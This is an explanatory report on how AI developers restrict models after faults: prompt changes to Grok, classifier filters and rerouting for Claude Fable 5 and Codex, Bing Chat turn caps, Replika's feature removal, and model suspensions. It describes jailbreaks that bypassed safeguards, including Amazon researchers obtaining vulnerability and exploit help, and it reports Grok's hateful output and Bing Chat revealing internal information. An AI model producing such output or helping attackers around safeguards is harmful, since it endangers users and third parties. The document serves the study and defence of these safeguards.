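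xAI's explanation has some gaps. Its first statement, quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, said that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", but the later account doesn't mention how that ban worked or whether it helped. PolitiFact reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions a few days before the incident, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found similar wording in the revised prompt, provided that the claims were well substantiated, and called xAI's account "a flimsy excuse". Without the ablation results, outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the outdated instructions and how much from the public ones.

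A week later, xAI used prompt changes as a stopgap for two faults in its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) quotes the new instructions, which told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and to avoid searching X or the web for questions about itself. According to The Decoder, xAI intended to correct the searches for Musk's views by changing the model itself.

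xAI later extended the instruction against searching with the words "even when asked". That closed an obvious way around it, but it also broadened the side effect. Someone who asked Grok to look up recent news coverage of Grok had a legitimate reason to want a search, and the prompt now told the model not to run one.

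## Filters and rerouting to a weaker model

Unlike a new line in a system prompt, which can affect every answer, a filter affects only the requests it flags, so it suits a danger confined to one subject, such as malicious software. If it flags a harmless request, the user gets an error or a weaker model's answer.

### The path of a request

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, has filters of this kind. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only vetted organisations can use. Anthropic gave Fable 5 separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model).

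A classifier typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold set by the developer, the system returns an error or passes the request to a fallback model. Otherwise, the main model answers. Some classifiers also check the answer, because a harmless-looking question can lead to a harmful reply. Anthropic at first sent flagged Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and notified the user.

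A flag can also affect more than one request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a customer's access to its most cyber-capable models if the customer's API traffic exceeds certain thresholds for suspicious activity. Further requests then return an error. If the customer has given each of its own users an identifier, OpenAI can cut off a single user after a human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, it also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. Customers who think the restriction is a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

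### Why most flags are wrong

In the earlier filter example, one request in 100 was harmful and 31% of the blocks were correct. The share of correct blocks is much lower when harmful requests are rarer. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

- Harmful requests flagged: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
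- Harmless requests flagged: 9,999,000 × 0.005 = 49,995
- Share of flags that are correct: 990 / (990 + 49,995) = 1.9%

The filter is 198 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one (0.99 / 0.005). But only one request in 10,000 is harmful, so the odds are still about 50 to 1 that a flagged request is harmless.

Catching the last 10 harmful requests would barely change this. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter would have to flag only about one harmless request in 10,000, instead of one in 200.

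The low share of correct flags limits what a developer can do with them. Suspending an account after a single flag would punish about 50 innocent users for each guilty one. Having people check every flag at a minute each would take about 850 hours a day. A second, stronger classifier could check the flagged requests more cheaply. If it kept 98% of the harmful ones and cleared 95% of the harmless ones, about 970 harmful and 2,500 harmless requests would remain, and 28% of the remaining flags would be correct. It would also clear 20 harmful requests that the first classifier had caught. These estimates hold only if the second classifier doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is an optimistic assumption if the developer trained both on similar data.

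Better classifiers raise fewer false flags, but most of their flags can still be wrong. At the flag rates Cunningham and colleagues reported for two generations of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, the older generation would raise 38,000 flags a day on the invented service and the newer would raise 5,000. Even if the newer classifiers caught all 1,000 harmful requests, only 20% of their flags would be correct.

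### Moving the threshold

The developer can change the balance between the two kinds of error by moving the threshold. The table gives three invented settings for the same service.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 200 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Middle | 990 | 10 | 50,000 | 2% |
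| Low | 999 | 1 | 500,000 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 190 more harmful requests and flags 45,000 more harmless ones, or about 237 for each extra harmful request caught. Lowering it from middle to low flags 50,000 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught. If missing one harmful request does as much harm as wrongly flagging 10,000 harmless ones, only the first step is worthwhile.

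The same comparison gives a rule for a single request. Let *p* be the probability that the request is harmful, *H* the harm from missing it if it is, and *C* the cost of flagging it if it isn't. The filter should flag the request when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If *H* is 10,000 times *C*, the filter should flag any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. A developer that fears a catastrophe may therefore be right to block requests it knows are almost certainly harmless.

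Rerouting to a weaker model lowers *C*, because the user still gets an answer, and that favours a lower threshold. But the weaker model may also help an attacker, so the benefit of rerouting is only the difference between the help the two models would give, and that difference is zero if the weaker model can do the harmful task equally well.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold for blocking requests to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's cybersecurity classifiers block plainly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding security flaws. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

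The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one narrow behaviour. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter's boundary may reach only requests that were harmless anyway. More serious jailbreaks unlock a specific harmful behaviour or, if they are "universal", a whole class of harmful behaviours.

The biology filter was even broader. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Programmers and office workers got the model sooner as a result, but the filter hurt doctors and biology students most.

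At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company hasn't said how many sessions it counted, how many requests were in a typical session, or what share of the flags were wrong. If flags were independent, a 5% session rate would mean flagging about 0.26% of requests with 20 requests per session, or about 0.05% with 100. The average also includes both programmers who may never have seen a fallback and biologists who may have seen one in nearly every session.

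Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first trial. It also reported that one outside partner found the model complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These tests show how hard the filter was to defeat, but they don't measure the share of real attacks it missed.

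Anthropic says the filters probably also lowered some benchmark scores. In the results that accompany *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's announcement of the next version, Fable 5 scored zero on any task in AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, where its safeguards intervened. Its total was 17.1%, compared with 26.9% for Anthropic's Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks the interventions affected.

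Anthropic also began requiring 30 days of data retention for all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar ability, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. A developer can't easily study wrongly flagged requests without keeping them, so making the filter more precise somewhat reduced business customers' privacy. In September, Anthropic let eligible business customers use Fable 5 without retention while it prepared a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure.

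### The July cyber classifier

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, after a US government order, and restored it on 1 July with an additional cyber classifier. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't cover other attacks, and outsiders can't tell how precise it is because Anthropic hasn't published the number of attempts or how much they varied. Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

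It is also unclear how much danger the block removed. According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the user may get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. The new classifier may have done more to address the government's concern than to keep the information from attackers.

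The classifier also produced more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced the classifier, but didn't give the false positive rate before or after the change. Replaying ordinary coding sessions through both versions would have provided those rates.

The classifier took about two weeks to build, with the model out of service, which was too slow for an emergency measure. A developer could have lowered the threshold of an existing classifier much sooner, but that would probably have flagged even more harmless work because it wouldn't have targeted the reported technique.

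Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity. Such a scale could help a developer decide when a quickly built filter is worth its false positives. Anthropic says the technique Amazon reported would score low for added ability.

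### Narrower filters in August and September

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. Its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

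The update lets Fable 5 answer more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback, which by then was the newer Opus 5. A better fallback makes false positives less of a problem for users without changing the threshold for rerouting. The developer has to check that the better model doesn't also help attackers more, and Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5.

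Anthropic says the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The company's September announcement describes the same improvement as 85% fewer flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That is a narrower claim, because the first description covers all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. Neither description includes the number of requests or the rate before the change. An 85% cut would leave about 14 fallbacks per 100 biology questions if the rate at launch was 95 per 100, but only three if it was 20.

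Anthropic also changed the cyber filter when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It claims that the filter produces 60% fewer false positives and that Claude Code users will see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeats the per-session figure without an independent measurement. The two claims are compatible if nearly all interventions had been false positives, as the base-rate calculation suggests. Anthropic doesn't say how many interventions an average session had before the change.

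Part of the improvement comes from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Two months earlier, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block a technique that mostly produced help with finding vulnerabilities. Requests that the old rules treated as ambiguous are now permitted, so interventions would have fallen even if the classifier were no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of the rule change from the effect of improvements to the classifier.

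The 60% cut is relative to the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which presumably included the July classifier and its extra false positives. If that classifier had doubled the number of interventions, a 60% cut would leave them at 80% of the June level.

On missed attacks, Anthropic reports tests by two outside organisations and automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan, and says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. It doesn't publish miss rates for the old and new filters on the same set of attacks. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the filter got better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones or mainly became more permissive.

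Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. He has a commercial interest in such customers, and Axios does not report how many left.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2

OpenAI had faced similar problems in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says that the model could take on long tasks involving research and tools, and that it was the first OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its safety framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that classifiers check for signs of suspicious cyber activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model.

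Some of these restrictions applied to whole accounts. An affected user could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that requires individuals to verify their identity. OpenAI recognised that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on each request.

Account-level checks can cause serious problems for heavy users even when a filter's error rate is low. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, and an account loses access after three flags in a week. Someone who sends 50 requests a week has about a 0.2% chance of losing access that week, while a programmer who sends 1,000 has about an 88% chance. These figures assume that flags are independent. In practice, flags will cluster on people whose work resembles an attack, so some light users will also lose access. A developer should test the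 rule that turns flags into account restrictions as well as the classifier.

On 12 February, a paying user wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the Hacker News forum, that Codex had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the answer. The user verified their identity, but the rerouting later returned.

Part of the rerouting that month seems to have come from a bug that flagged accounts by mistake, which OpenAI apparently fixed. OpenAI doesn't give the number of affected users in its documentation. It says it expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but readers can't work out the share of users from that without knowing how many requests each person sent. OpenAI was also forecasting how the safeguards would normally operate, so its estimate is of little use for judging the effect of a bug.

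Complaints about false positives continued after February. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide on an independent blog, collects reports of flags on login code, network software, security tests and even user interface cleanup. The reports come from people who noticed a problem and wrote about it, so they can't establish how often false positives occurred, but they can supply cases for a replay test.

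The guide also advises people to state a defensive purpose in their prompts. An honest explanation may help a classifier, but an attacker can write the same one. A classifier trained to give such statements much weight will produce fewer false positives but be easier to bypass.

### Silent and announced rerouting

At first, Codex showed no notice when OpenAI rerouted a request. *Cyber Safety* says that the latest test version of Codex had one and that other versions would follow within days. A message relayed in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, described a plan to add notices throughout Codex with a link to identity verification. Until then, users could find the responding model's name in the logs if they knew where to look.

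Anthropic initially applied one of Fable 5's restrictions without notifying users. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card disclosed the restriction, which covered requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable 5 still answered these requests itself, but the system deliberately made its answers less effective. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 3,000 requests a day on the invented service, but didn't say how many of those would be false positives.

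Researchers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. A visible notice addresses the complaints about secrecy, but Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering others.

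The next day, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the restriction visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

A developer may prefer not to tell users that they have been rerouted, because attackers who see a notice know they have triggered the filter and can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears. Hiding the rerouting makes this slower, though an attacker who knows both models well may still recognise the weaker one's answers. Hiding it may also be easier to defend for a few hours in an emergency, if the developer has had no time to build a notice.

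False positives are harder for ordinary users to deal with when they aren't told about them. Someone who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote a piece of code may trust it or spend hours looking for a fault in their own work, when they could have checked the code more carefully, rephrased the request or used another service. A scientist testing Fable 5 could unknowingly publish results from deliberately weakened answers. Companies that must record which model did a piece of work would need to search their logs for rerouted requests.

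A hidden filter also deprives the developer of evidence. It will produce few complaints even if it makes many mistakes, because people can't report a wrongful flag they haven't noticed. Users who do notice a problem may blame something else. In one incident, users told OpenAI that their Codex allowance was running out too fast, and OpenAI traced some of the reports to its abuse and fraud systems, which had wrongly limited certain accounts.

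A notice can name the model that answered and offer a way to report a mistake without revealing the filter's score or the words that triggered it. Attackers would still learn that the filter had flagged them, but the developer can watch for accounts that repeatedly reword flagged requests. For most filters, a brief notice is probably better than silence, since ordinary users lose much more from a hidden change than attackers gain from the notice.

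## Feature limits and usage caps

A feature limit restricts a function regardless of what the user requests, so it doesn't depend on a filter that will misclassify some requests. The developer might switch off image generation, end conversations after a set number of messages, or let only certain users upload files. These limits are simple to impose and explain, but they stop harmless uses along with harmful ones.

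### How a limit reduces exposure

Removing a feature prevents any fault that occurs only when someone uses it. A cap keeps the feature but limits how much anyone can use it, which helps when harm grows with volume or when a fault appears only after long use. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, agents destabilise a small country after a company raises its hourly limit on prompts. Under the old limit, such agents have to stop a few minutes into each hour, so hardly anyone finds them usable.

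A developer can also limit who may use a function, for example by age, country or whether they pay. Restricting a function to paying customers reduces the number of users and leaves payment records that may help identify abusers, but the fault remains for those customers. If paying customers are 5% of users and send 40% of the harmful requests, the restriction stops at most 60% of those requests and takes the function away from 95% of users.

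Before limiting a function, the developer needs to know whether the fault occurs only in that function, whether users can reach it another way, and which legitimate uses depend on it.

The developer can check whether the fault occurs outside the function by running the incident cases with the function on and off, and by searching a sample of sessions that never used it. In July 2025, xAI disabled Grok's reply bot on X but left its other services running, which was safe only if the harmful instructions did not affect those services.

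To check for other routes, testers send the same requests through the website, the phone app, the API and any partner's product. Less obviously, a model that has lost its image generator may still write code that draws a picture. Suppose 90% of harmful outputs come from the restricted function, and half of the people the limit stops move to a route that still works. The limit then prevents 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the harmful outputs, although a test of the restricted function alone would show complete success. After imposing the limit, the developer should watch for a rise in traffic on the other routes.

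Usage records show how often people use a function but are a poor guide to how much they need it. A function that appears in 1% of sessions might be the only reason some customers pay. Providers can learn more by calculating what share of each customer's work involves the function and asking customers with a high share how much they need it.

### Choosing the length of a cap

If a fault becomes more likely as a conversation gets longer, the developer can choose a cap on conversation length by measuring the fault rate at each stage. The table gives invented figures for a chatbot, where a turn is one question and its answer.

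| Part of the conversation | Turns per day | Faults per 100,000 turns | Faults per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 1 to 5 | 300,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Turns 6 to 15 | 80,000 | 10 | 8 |
| After turn 15 | 20,000 | 100 | 20 |

A cap of 15 turns would prevent 20 of the 31 daily faults and remove 5% of all turns, while a cap of five would prevent 28 faults and remove 25%. The stricter cap would prevent eight more faults but remove 80,000 more turns, which is worthwhile only if one fault does at least as much harm as interrupting 10,000 turns.

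People who reach the cap may start a new conversation. If all 100,000 turns removed by the stricter cap moved to new conversations, they would cause about one fault a day at the lower fault rate, and the cap would still prevent 27 a day. That estimate does not hold if users paste the old conversation into the new one, because the model would again be processing a long text. A replay test should include some conversations restarted this way.

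### Microsoft's caps on Bing Chat

On 17 February 2023, soon after it gave early users a chatbot built into its Bing search engine, Microsoft limited them to five turns per session and 50 per day. Researchers and journalists had got the chatbot to become "emotional" or confused, or to reveal internal information, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023).

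Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, the post announcing the caps, explains that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. After five turns, Bing asked the user to start a new topic and cleared the earlier conversation so that it would not confuse the model.

Microsoft justified the caps by saying that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It gave no number for the "vast majority". The 1% figure is little help in judging a five-turn cap, because 50 messages make 25 turns if Microsoft counted questions and answers separately. The cap would also cut short conversations of six to 24 turns, and Microsoft didn't say how many of those there were. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot went wrong at each conversation length. The post doesn't mention any test of the cap.

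A session cap should reduce confusion that builds up over long conversations, but it doesn't stop someone from trying to extract internal information in the first message. The daily cap was less suited to the problem, since a user could still use all 50 turns in ten short sessions. It might have limited repeated attempts to provoke the chatbot, though Microsoft didn't give that as a reason.

Ordinary searches also counted towards a user's chat total at first, so someone could use up part of the allowance without chatting. When Microsoft first raised the caps, to six turns per session and 60 per day, it announced that it would correct this. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* also reports a backlash on social media against the original caps.

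| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

The correction for ordinary searches arrived with the increase of 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). The session cap rose to eight turns in early March, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023), then briefly fell back to six by mistake. Microsoft's head of advertising and web services called this a regression and apologised, as reported in Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*. An unrelated change can reset a cap, so the developer should monitor the value in force.

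When the session cap reached 10, a Microsoft executive said that "steady progress" on quality had given the company confidence to expand its testing, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reports that Microsoft also tested the increase to 20 before extending it to all users. Raising a cap in small steps lets a developer check for the fault at each new session length. But none of these announcements includes a fault rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved or the first cap had been stricter than necessary.

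### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Users of the Replika app each talk to their own AI companion, and about half treat it as a romantic partner. Subscribers could engage in erotic role-play with the companion until February 2023. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the feature disappeared and what happened to its users.

On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning them. Chatbots that had engaged in it now replied, "let's change the subject".

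Users didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Some described it as a sudden sexual rejection. Moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, the company let everyone who had signed up before 1 February return to their original companion, with erotic role-play restored.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023. They used two language models to classify each post's sentiment and emotion, then compared posts from before and after 3 February.

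| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

People posted four times as much after the change, so the share of negative posts is more informative than the number. That share rose from about 25% to about 38%, and its daily level stayed higher than before on all but one day for nearly a month. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain it.

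The model's classifications were imprecise. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labelled as sad and found explicit sadness in 65. In 60 of the 100, the writer linked the sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 to its complete loss. Many people were reacting at least partly as customers who had lost something they had paid for, since posts about refunds were five times as common as posts about mental health.

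The Reddit data can't show how common distress was among all Replika users, because people who post in such forums are probably more attached to the app than most. Posts also can't establish that someone's mental health got worse. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their research is correlational, so it doesn't prove causation.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 320 users of AI companion apps. Each participant imagined an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in deep conversation. Some also read that the company would let them return to the original version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn their companion, on a scale up to 100.

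| Imagined update | No option to return | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8 | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return reduced mourning after the harmful change, but mourning was still far higher than with no change. When nothing had changed, the option slightly increased mourning, perhaps because participants suspected a hidden difference. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the Reddit posts, but the experiment measured how people expect to feel about an imagined event. It also offered an immediate return, which a developer can't offer if the feature is unsafe. A promise to restore the feature later might work less well.

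In another experiment, 302 participants imagined improvements to their companion. The mourning score was 14 for no change, 21 for better language understanding, and 40 for an update that allowed the companion to love hundreds of other users at the same time. Technical quality was therefore a poor guide to how people would react, and a standard replay test, which scores the answers, would miss this kind of harm.

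### Later research on companion apps

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. Users often described distress at separation, depressive symptoms and grief after updates, new content filters or shutdowns. The reviewers call their conclusion preliminary. The studies mostly describe people who were already attached to a companion, so they don't show how an ordinary chatbot user would react to losing a feature.

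The review also found that some users export their conversation histories, record their companion's personality traits and write prompts that recreate the companion on another service. A safety restriction could therefore send the most attached users to a service with weaker safeguards, where the original developer can no longer see whether they come to harm.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Half were due to safety concerns or to legal and other outside rules. In 20 cases, the company did not give users adequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using an older version. When Replika removed erotic role-play, it provided neither adequate notice nor practical help.

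For 19 of these changes, Do and colleagues analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used automatic classifiers to measure signs of distress and adjusted for trends in three unrelated forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. After a change, the odds of a post expressing distress rose by an average of 10% for anxiety, 6% for stress and 11.5% for suicidal thoughts. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would afterwards. The plausible range for suicidal thoughts is from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%, so the average effect could be close to zero.

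The type of change made more difference. Do and colleagues classified each change by whether it removed something that users relied on to maintain the relationship, such as a particular model or kind of conversation. The rise in the odds of suicidal expression was about 46% greater after these removals than after other changes. The rise in loneliness was about 49% greater when the company offered no practical help. Both estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 19 events, and the first could plausibly be from 10% to 91%.

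The sample also leans towards controversial changes, because Do and colleagues included a change only if they found evidence of a negative reaction or if users had lost access to a companion altogether. The averages therefore can't predict the effect of a typical feature limit. The comparison between types of change is more useful to a developer, though companies that offered help may have differed in other ways too.

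Advance notice had no clear effect on the immediate reaction in this analysis, but signs of depression grew faster over the following two weeks when notice had been poor. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss after a warning than after a sudden ending. Replika's users did not know what had been restricted or when the decision would be reviewed. A developer facing an emergency may have no time to warn users, but it can usually tell them what it has restricted and when it expects to review the decision.

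To explain why some changes hurt more than others, Ru (2026) proposes in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* that people recognise a particular AI by its appearance and voice, its usual behaviour, and its history with them, and that the importance of each depends on the relationship. If so, removing one feature could upset people much more than removing another that accounts for the same share of use. Ru presents this as a prediction and has not tested it. De Freitas and colleagues did find, in a supplementary study, that people considered losing erotic role-play a greater change to their companion's identity than losing its facial expressions.

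### Matching the limit to the fault

Microsoft's session cap matched the problem more closely than Replika's feature removal did. Microsoft had identified long conversations as the cause and shortened them. Replika removed the feature from adults worldwide, although the Italian order concerned Italian users and the reported danger was to minors. Replika's stronger age checks addressed that danger more directly. The company restored the feature to older accounts in March, so it could distinguish them from new ones by then, though it may not have been able to in February.

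Bing users had to start a new conversation after five turns, which mattered more to someone working through a long problem than to someone looking up a fact. Replika's change most affected paying subscribers, who had paid $19.99 a month or $299.99 for a lifetime subscription. Some free users also reported that their companions' personalities had changed, so the effects probably went beyond the feature the company meant to remove.

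A limit aimed only at the group at risk can still hurt the people it is meant to protect. Character.AI, another companion service, came under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by late November, and it limited them to two hours of chat a day before the ban took effect. Adults kept the service, so the limit was narrower than Replika's, but Do and colleagues note that later research found the loss of access highly distressing for some users.

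Neither Microsoft's announcement nor De Freitas and colleagues' account of Replika describes a test before the limit took effect. Microsoft could have replayed troubled conversations with caps of five, 10 and 20 turns. For Replika, a replay would have shown whether the companion still produced sexual content, but the company would have had to ask users to learn how they would feel about the change. De Freitas and colleagues recommend testing whether users still see the companion as the same one, perhaps with psychologists' help. Their experiment needed only a short description of an update and a few questions, so a company could run a similar survey in advance for each feature it might have to switch off.

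## Temporary suspension of a whole model

A developer can suspend a whole model if it can't confine a fault to one function or doesn't yet know where the fault occurs. Suspension stops legitimate uses of the model as well as harmful ones. How much users lose depends largely on what their software does when the model is unavailable.

### What happens when a model disappears

Every API request names the model that should answer it. To suspend a model, the developer configures the servers to reject requests for it. The weights stay in storage, so the developer can restore the model later. In a chat app, the developer also removes the model from the menu or greys it out, and new sessions start on a different model.

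Suspending a model can leave a running task unfinished. A coding assistant sends the model a new request after each step, so a suspension will often fall between two steps. If the assistant was renaming a function in 30 files and had changed 12, the program may no longer run. The user then needs either a copy saved before the task began or another model that can finish the renaming.

Claude Code users can choose a model by its exact name or by an alias. According to Anthropic's guide *Model configuration*, the alias "best" selects Fable if the user has access to it, and otherwise the same model as the alias "opus". An alias like this can keep a program running through a suspension, while a request with the exact name fails. But it also moves the customer's work to a model they may never have tested.

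Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their own cloud platforms, so Anthropic has to ask each of them to withdraw a model. Companies that build products on those platforms or on Anthropic's API also have their own menus and notices to change. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to look for aliases, routing rules and suppliers' services that might still call a suspended model.

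Stored conversations normally survive a suspension because the developer keeps the text separately from the model. Claude Code resumes most saved sessions on the model they used before, but if Anthropic has retired that model, it picks one from the user's other settings. Closing an account, however, can cut users off from their records. In November 2026, some OpenAI customers said they had lost saved chats and memories when their accounts closed, according to unverified reports in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026).

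A saved conversation may not work with another model. Fable 5's answers include "thinking blocks", which are data representing the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells customers to send these blocks back unchanged when they continue a conversation on the same model. The API rejects blocks that a customer has edited, reordered or partly dropped, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Customers whose software stores conversations should therefore test whether the fallback model accepts them. Users of the code editor Cursor had a related problem, though it didn't involve a suspension. In the forum thread *Fable 5 Model Not Available*, Cursor's staff traced an error to the format of Fable 5's thinking steps and told users that the affected conversations could not continue.

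Suspending one model can also break a feature of another. Auto mode on Fable 5 used to fail for organisations that hadn't enabled Opus 4.8, because the feature's classifier depended on that model. A suspension of Opus 4.8 might therefore have disabled auto mode for people who never chose Opus 4.8. Anthropic fixed this by letting the classifier use the best Opus model available.

### Errors and fallbacks

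A request to a suspended model can have three outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens to the request | What the customer has to do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | It fails | Choose another model and send it again | Work stops |
| Automatic fallback | The developer or the app sends it to another model | Nothing | The customer doesn't notice the change |
| Configured fallback | The customer's software sends it to a model the customer chose | Set up the fallback beforehand | A mistake in the settings stays hidden until the suspension |

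When a filter flags a Fable request in Anthropic's own apps, automatic fallback applies by default. This fallback depends on Fable remaining in service for all other requests, so it may not cover a suspension of the whole model.

Some Cursor users couldn't use Fable 5 for a different reason, which was that they had not yet accepted the model's data retention policy. The editor automatically switched them to its own default model, Composer 2.5 Fast. Someone replying in the forum thread *Fable 5 selection switches to Composer and re-enables Composer model* agreed that the editor shouldn't do this without showing a clear error.

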